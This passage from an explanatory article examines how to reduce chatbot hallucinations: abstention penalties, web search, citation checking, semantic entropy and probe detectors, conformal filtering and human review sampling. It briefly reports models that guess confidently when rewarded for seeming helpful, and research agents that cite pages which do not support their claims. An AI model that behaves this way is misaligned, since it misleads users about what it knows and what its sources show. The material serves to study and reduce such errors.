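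The threshold may also need resetting for each kind of question. Moon adjusted small models' confidence scores using one set of trivia questions, then applied a 75% threshold to another set. This method did worse than just adding the "I abstain" line.

### The price in unanswered questions

Suppose a chatbot answers a billion factual questions and gets 5% wrong (all figures here are invented). If its developer then makes it abstain on 10% of those questions, or 100 million, the number of false answers this prevents depends on which questions it declines.

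| Questions the chatbot declines | False answers left | Right answers lost | Right answers lost per false answer prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 10% | 45 million | 95 million | 19 |
| 10% on which it would have erred 30% of the time | 20 million | 70 million | 2.3 |
| 10% that include every error | 0 | 50 million | 1 |

The middle row is the most realistic. In it, the chatbot gives 30 million fewer false answers, but 70 million people who would have got a right answer get none. By the scoring rule, that is worthwhile only if a false answer does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. This is surely the case for drug doses, but most people would rather have a guess about film trivia.

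A chatbot that gets 5% of questions wrong can't usefully abstain on 10% of them, even if it knows exactly which answers are wrong, because half of those abstentions would replace right answers. As models improve, the best abstention rate for a given penalty for wrong answers should usually fall.

Some of the 100 million people will find the answer on a website, and some will ask a second chatbot that is more willing to guess. If that chatbot also gets 30% of these questions wrong, the people who switch are as likely to get a wrong answer as before, even though the first company's error count has fallen.

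That possibility also gives companies a commercial reason not to make their models abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* notes that training on human ratings can treat abstention as unhelpful. That doesn't show how many false answers users would tolerate to avoid hearing "I don't know". People who rate single replies may also prefer a confident answer they wouldn't want if they knew how often such answers were wrong.

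Leaderboards that rank by accuracy add to the pressure on models to guess. They would put GPT-5 well ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 on the plain SimpleQA questions. If each wrong answer loses a point, Claude scores slightly higher, with 7 points per 100 questions to GPT-5's 5, because it declined about a third of the questions and GPT-5 declined only about 7%. Kalai and colleagues didn't design the experiment to compare models, so these scores shouldn't be used to judge either one.

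### Who has adopted penalties

Some benchmark makers and developers already subtract points for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis does so in its main AA-Omniscience score. Kalai and colleagues also mention the "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. That score gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Both scores correspond to L = 1, a threshold of 50%, which is low for medicine or law.

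Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model the penalty, in addition to using a net score that subtracts points. Researchers now routinely tell models the penalty in experiments, including Moon's. It's harder to tell whether companies do this when they train or select commercial models, since they rarely publish the rewards they use.

Other prominent tests still report accuracy. *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Google's collection of factuality tests from December 2025, gives GPT-5 55.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 30.6% on closed-book questions. Accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model declined to answer and how often it made something up. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few separate hallucination tests won't change this, because developers will keep optimising for the main ones. They cite Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which reported that hallucination benchmarks had not caught on widely among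 AI researchers.

The proposers of stated penalties acknowledge that users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be. Even a model that follows stated thresholds perfectly therefore has to choose its own when, for example, someone asks about a medicine without giving one. The three-way scoring also leaves out useful replies between an answer and an abstention, such as "sometime in autumn" for a birthday or "I would guess 1987, but check". Scoring these as abstentions gives a model no reason to offer them, while scoring them as answers may penalise an honest guess as heavily as a confident invention.

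## Search, detectors and checks around the model

A chatbot that abstains avoids a false answer but leaves the user's question unanswered. Web search can supply the missing fact, and it works very well for short questions. GPT-5 Thinking got 40% of the SimpleQA questions wrong without web access, but Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% right for the same model with search. Each SimpleQA question has one short, published answer, and search helps less when an answer makes many detailed claims.

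### What search fixes

HalluHard, a test that Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The tested model is instructed to cite a source for its factual claims.

In the first three fields, a grading program takes up to five claims from each answer and looks up the cited sources, including the full text of PDFs. It checks whether the source exists as cited and supports the claim, and counts the claim as a hallucination if either check fails. In one example, a model cited the right paper for SimpleQA but wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when its designers had required answers that don't change over time. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the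 grader instead marks the whole answer as a hallucination if it contains an invented package, import or function.

The table gives the hallucination rates with and without search, in percent.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
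| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search cut Opus's average hallucination rate from 60% to 30%. That average mixes claim-level rates from three fields with an answer-level rate from programming, so the separate rows are more informative. With search, Opus's rate in programming and GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate in law rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain.

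The 60% of Opus's claims counted as hallucinations include some true ones, because a claim fails if its citation has the wrong year or its source supports only part of it. The grader's verdicts also matched those of two human annotators less often on whether the source supported the claim (88%) than on whether it existed (97%).

On research questions, search cut Opus's false references from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, and its unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. Nearly all claims with false references also count as unsupported, because a source that doesn't exist can't support anything. Subtracting the false-reference rate from the overall hallucination rate leaves the share of claims whose only problem is unsupported content.

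| Research questions, % of claims | Source false | Source real, claim unsupported | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 16.0 |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1 | 47.2 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 47.4 |

Search removed about four-fifths of the false references from both models. It halved the share of Opus's claims that cited a real source that didn't support them, but hardly changed that share for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

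The likely reason is that a page of search results already shows titles and addresses, which is all a model needs to cite something real. The model has to open the source and read the right passage to find out whether it supports a claim. Fan and colleagues note that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they retrieved, and many research papers are mainly available as PDFs. Opus cited encyclopedic pages more often, while GPT-5.2 Thinking cited papers more often, so some of Opus's advantage may come from choosing sources that are easier to read.

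### Citations in newer research agents

In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as agents that search the web and write a report with links. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the linked page supported only 39–77% of the claims, depending on the model. Newer models weren't reliably better. Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 77%, while its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 54% and GPT-5.4 scored 48%.

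GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 cited sources less accurately when they were allowed more tool calls, such as searches. The pages GPT-5.4 linked to supported 79% of its claims when it could make only two calls, but 17% when it could make up to 150. For Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models lose track of which fact came from which page.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) gives an example of this kind of mistake. A research agent wrote that the accounting firm PwC's $1 billion investment in AI was about 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited the firm's press release. The release confirms the $1 billion but doesn't mention the percentage, which came from two other documents that the agent had read but not cited. A reader who follows the link can't confirm the percentage, though it may still be correct.

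The 17% probably exaggerates the problem. The program that Onweller and colleagues used assigns each link to all the preceding sentences in the passage that lack one, so it fails some sentences that the agent may not have meant the link to support. A model also did the grading, after the researchers calibrated it on 50–100 judgements. The drop between two calls and 150 is large enough that some of it is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

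### Comparing several answers to the same question

A detector gives an answer a score for how likely it is to be false. One of the best-known methods is semantic entropy, from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which relies on the fact that a guess often changes when someone asks again. It needs only the question and the ability to query the model repeatedly:

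1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with the usual randomness in its choice of words.
2. Have another model group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one.
3. Measure how widely the answers spread across the groups.

In the simpler version of the method, the measure of spread is

semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

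where p is the share of answers in each group and Σ adds up the groups. If five of ten answers name the right target of the drug sotorasib and five name the same wrong one, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. It is 0 if all ten answers agree and 2.3 if all ten differ. The system then flags answers to any question whose entropy is above a cutoff.

Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy as its AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.70 for the best alternative tested. For longer texts, the method splits the text into claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and compares the model's new answers with the claim.

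Some of the method's mistakes come from how it groups answers. When a model gave the launch of BSkyB's digital service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method treated these as different answers and wrongly flagged them. The method also takes a lot of computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers, so ten answers can require up to 45 comparisons.

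### Using the model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether an answer is true. The developer collects answers that people or another model have labelled true or false, records the model's activity while it produced each one, and trains the probe to distinguish true answers from false ones. The "known entity" and "unknown entity" signals that researchers found in Gemma models may help explain why this can work. A probe needs only one answer per question, so it takes little compute, but a company that uses someone else's model over the internet usually can't access the internal activity the probe needs.

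*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions. The table shows the range of AUROC values across the four main models, which have 3 to 14 billion parameters. SAPLMA is a probe, and perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words.

| Detector | Question answering | Summarising |
|---|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence | 0.62–0.68 | 0.51–0.56 |
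| Perplexity | 0.67–0.76 | 0.54–0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59–0.66 | 0.52–0.56 |
| SAPLMA | 0.74–0.81 | 0.57–0.67 |

Semantic entropy did much worse in Li and colleagues' tests than in the original study. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Li and colleagues used newer models, different questions (some of them multiple-choice) and five answers per question instead of ten. But a company can't assume it will get the original score of 0.79 on its own traffic. On summaries, several of the detectors were barely better than guessing.

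The probe had an advantage because Li and colleagues trained and tested it on separate parts of each dataset, so it had already seen questions of the same kind. In the original study of semantic entropy, a simple probe became less accurate when trained on one dataset and tested on another. Chatbot users keep asking new kinds of questions, and semantic entropy needs no labelled examples of them.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) combines the two methods by training a probe to predict semantic entropy from a single answer. This avoids most of the computation, but in Li and colleagues' comparison its AUROC on question answering varied from 0.65 to 0.81 depending on the model.

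### Falsehoods that the model repeats

If a model has learned a false fact, all ten of its answers may agree, giving a semantic entropy of 0. This limit is stated in the original paper. Many invented package names came back every time researchers repeated the prompt, so comparing the answers would not have flagged them.

A model can also be confidently wrong on questions it has the information to answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), 10% to 40% of hallucinations on such questions had a certainty score above the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones. *HACK* (2025) found a similar range, 9–43%, across other models and prompts. Raising the cutoff to catch these errors would also flag many correct answers.

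A probe can catch some consistent errors because it is trained on examples labeled true or false and doesn't rely on disagreement between answers. Whoever writes those labels has to know the truth. Another model can also check the answers, but models share many of their errors.

### Deleting claims until an error limit holds

A detector's score doesn't tell a developer how many errors will remain. Conformal methods use the scores to set a limit, for example that at most 10% of answers may contain a false claim. The developer first collects answers to typical questions, splits them into claims, has a detector give each claim a confidence score, and has people label each claim true or false. The rest is arithmetic:

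1. For each answer, find the highest score of any false claim in it. Deleting every claim with that score or lower would remove all the falsehoods from that answer.
2. Sort these scores from lowest to highest. With 99 answers and a limit of 10%, take the 90th as the cutoff. (In general, with n answers and a limit of α, it is number (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.)
3. In every new answer, delete all claims that score at or below the cutoff.

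The proof assumes that the new answer comes from the same mix as the 99 labelled ones. The cutoff needed to remove all its false claims is then equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among theirs. The chosen cutoff is high enough in 90 of those positions, so at least 90% of new answers end up with no false claims.

The guarantee holds for any detector, but a poor detector can make the answers useless. Suppose the detector gives the highest possible score to a false claim in 20% of the labelled answers. The 90th score is then also the highest possible one, and the system has to delete every claim in every answer. The empty answers satisfy the limit because they contain no falsehoods.

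The limit also applies only to the average over all questions. A chatbot could stay below 10% overall while making errors in 30% of its answers about medicines. The guarantee fails if people start asking different questions from the ones the developer labelled. Even when it holds, a 10% limit allows 100,000 faulty answers in a million.

### A filter on a million answers

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers, 5% of them false, and a filter flags 80% of the false answers and 10% of the right ones (all invented values). The filter catches 40,000 false answers and misses 10,000. It also flags 95,000 right answers, so only 30% of its flags are correct. The second row of the table applies the same filter to a better chatbot. The third row uses a weaker filter, with the 0.79 AUROC of the original semantic entropy study. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width,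 this filter catches about 44% of false answers when it flags 10% of right ones.

| Case | False answers caught | False answers missed | Right answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false, filter catches 80% | 40,000 | 10,000 | 95,000 | 30% |
| 1% false, filter catches 80% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 99,000 | 7% |
| 5% false, filter catches 44% | 22,000 | 28,000 | 95,000 | 19% |

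The first filter is better than it may look, because catching 80% with 10% false alarms would normally mean an AUROC of at least 0.85. None of the detectors in Li and colleagues' comparison averaged that high on question answering.

A filter with this many false alarms is much more useful for deciding when to search than for deciding what to block. If the system withholds the flagged answers, users lose 2.4 right answers for every false one prevented, about the same ratio as in the realistic example of abstention. If people review them at two minutes each, the 135,000 flags take 4,500 hours. If the system instead runs a search for each flagged question and answers again, a false alarm adds only a few seconds and some computing, and the user still gets an answer.

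The better chatbot in the second row produces nearly as many flags as the first, but only one in 13 is correct. A reviewer who sees that many false alarms is likely to start approving answers without reading them closely.

### Checks that don't depend on judgement

A program can check whether a web address opens or whether a software package is in the registry without interpreting any text. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that models cite. They counted an address as invented if it didn't open and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had never saved a copy. By this test, 3–13% of the addresses from ten commercial models and agents were invented.

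Rao and colleagues then gave three models a short program that runs the test and let them correct their own citations before answering. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also report that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's remaining addresses were probably invented, which isn't quite consistent with the 0.6% because invented addresses should be a subset of the dead ones, but the improvement is large on either figure.

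The program couldn't classify 10–20% of the addresses, partly because some websites block automated visitors. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept suggesting addresses that the program had already rejected, and 7.5% of its final links were dead. Ordinary software could prevent this by deleting rejected links automatically.

A working link is weak evidence that the linked page supports the claim next to it. In Onweller and colleagues' test, only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed, but the linked pages supported fewer than half of the model's claims. Many court filings likewise cite a real ruling that doesn't support the argument, and looking up the ruling's name would not reveal the error.

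Programmers have a stronger check, because they can run the code. Fan and colleagues give the example of a call to "read_jsonl" in pandas, a Python package for handling data. The package exists, so it would pass a registry lookup, but pandas has no such function and running the line produces an error. Invented functions were more common in their test than invented packages or imports, so a registry lookup alone would have missed most of the problem.

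Lookups can also raise false alarms when a program misreads what it is looking up. This happened in the audit of language-processing papers, where most of the flagged papers turned out to be fine. A failed lookup should therefore prompt a second search before anyone accuses an author or deletes a citation.

### Deciding what people should review

People can't read a million answers, so a company has to choose which ones they see. Reviewing an answer is worthwhile if

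chance that it is false × chance that the reviewer notices × harm prevented > cost of the review

Suppose a review costs $1 and reviewers notice 60% of errors. Both values are invented, and people often notice fewer. With the first filter in the table, a flagged answer has a 30% chance of being false, so reviewing it is worthwhile if a false answer would do more than about $6 of harm. An unflagged answer has a 1.2% chance of being false, so the harm would have to exceed about $144. A company could therefore skip review for answers about film trivia, review flagged answers about refunds, and review every answer that sets a medicine dose, whether or not the filter flagged it.

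This assumes that the company can recognise the subject before sending the answer, and that the user can wait. A hospital can hold a draft letter until a doctor has read it, but a public chatbot that replies in seconds has to rely on automatic checks and refer the riskiest questions to a person.

### Sampling live answers against a limit

A company also needs to know whether its checks still work after it changes the model or users start asking different questions. It can set a limit for the error rate, have reviewers check a random sample of live answers each week, and act when the error rate in the sample exceeds the limit.

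Suppose the limit on the error rate is 2% and reviewers check 1,000 answers a week. If the true rate is exactly 2%, they will find 20 errors on average, and 29 or more in only about 3% of weeks. The company can treat 29 or more errors as an alarm. If the true rate doubles to 4%, the next sample will trigger the alarm about 97% of the time. If it rises only to 2.5%, the chance in any one week is about one in four, so detecting a small change takes several weeks or a bigger sample.

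If a model gives a million answers a day, a rise in its error rate from 2% to 4% adds 140,000 false answers in a week. Checking 1,000 answers a day would catch the rise sooner, but at two minutes per answer it would take about 33 hours of reviewing each day. OpenAI uses automatic graders on real ChatGPT conversations. Such graders can check far more answers than people can, provided that people keep measuring how often the graders are wrong.

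The sample has to include answers that the filter didn't flag, or the company won't find out what the filter misses. The company also has to decide in advance what it will do when an alarm goes off, such as returning to the previous model or switching off answers on one subject. Otherwise the people responsible may delay acting while they argue about whether the alarm was due to chance.

### Results from real use

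*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes the aim in hospitals as reducing risk through several layers of safeguards, not eliminating hallucinations. Heydari and Alavi (2026) reviewed the literature in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* and similarly recommend combining several kinds of safeguard, including checks on the evidence and human oversight. But only five of the 21 sources that met their criteria were empirical, and the other 16 were reviews, conceptual papers or opinions.

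Four of those five found that a single safeguard helped. In one, which tested only 150 questions, a system that retrieved urology documents gave better answers than the same kind of model without them in 88.5% of cases. A model with 8 billion parameters and access to documents also outperformed a 70-billion-parameter model without them. In another, using a model to judge the output reportedly cut hallucinations by 70%, but nobody had deployed the system.

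Commercial research tools that search a legal database hallucinated far less often than general-purpose models did in a separate study. But this wasn't a controlled comparison, and lawyers still couldn't rely on the tools without checking their answers. A company could get much better evidence by turning a check on for a random half of its users and having people grade answers from both groups.

### Whether the checks fail together

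Suppose a system has three checks and each misses 20% of false answers. If their misses are independent, 0.8% of false answers get past all three, or 400 of the 50,000 in the earlier example. Now suppose that all three checks miss the same 10% of false answers and that their other misses are independent. Each check still misses 20% overall, but about 5,060 false answers get through, nearly 13 times as many.

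A false claim on a widely copied web page could easily pass several checks at once. The search finds the page and the model repeats the claim. Because the model is given the same page each time, ten answers will probably agree, and the semantic entropy will be close to 0. The link works, the page supports the claim, and a reviewer who opens it will see the same sentence. Each check can work correctly and still miss the error, because they all depend on the same page.

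Similarly, in *Flycatcher*, three rounds of AI review failed to stop the lawyer from filing invented cases. Looking the cases up in a legal database would have exposed them, because the result of a lookup doesn't depend on how plausible a language model rates the case. A second check is more useful if it uses different evidence from the first, even if it is less accurate on its own.

A company can measure how much its checks overlap by having people review a random sample of answers that passed them all. In the example, about one in 190 of those answers would be false if the checks shared a blind spot, and about one in 2,400 if they didn't. A careful review of 1,000 answers would find around five errors in the first case and usually none in the second.
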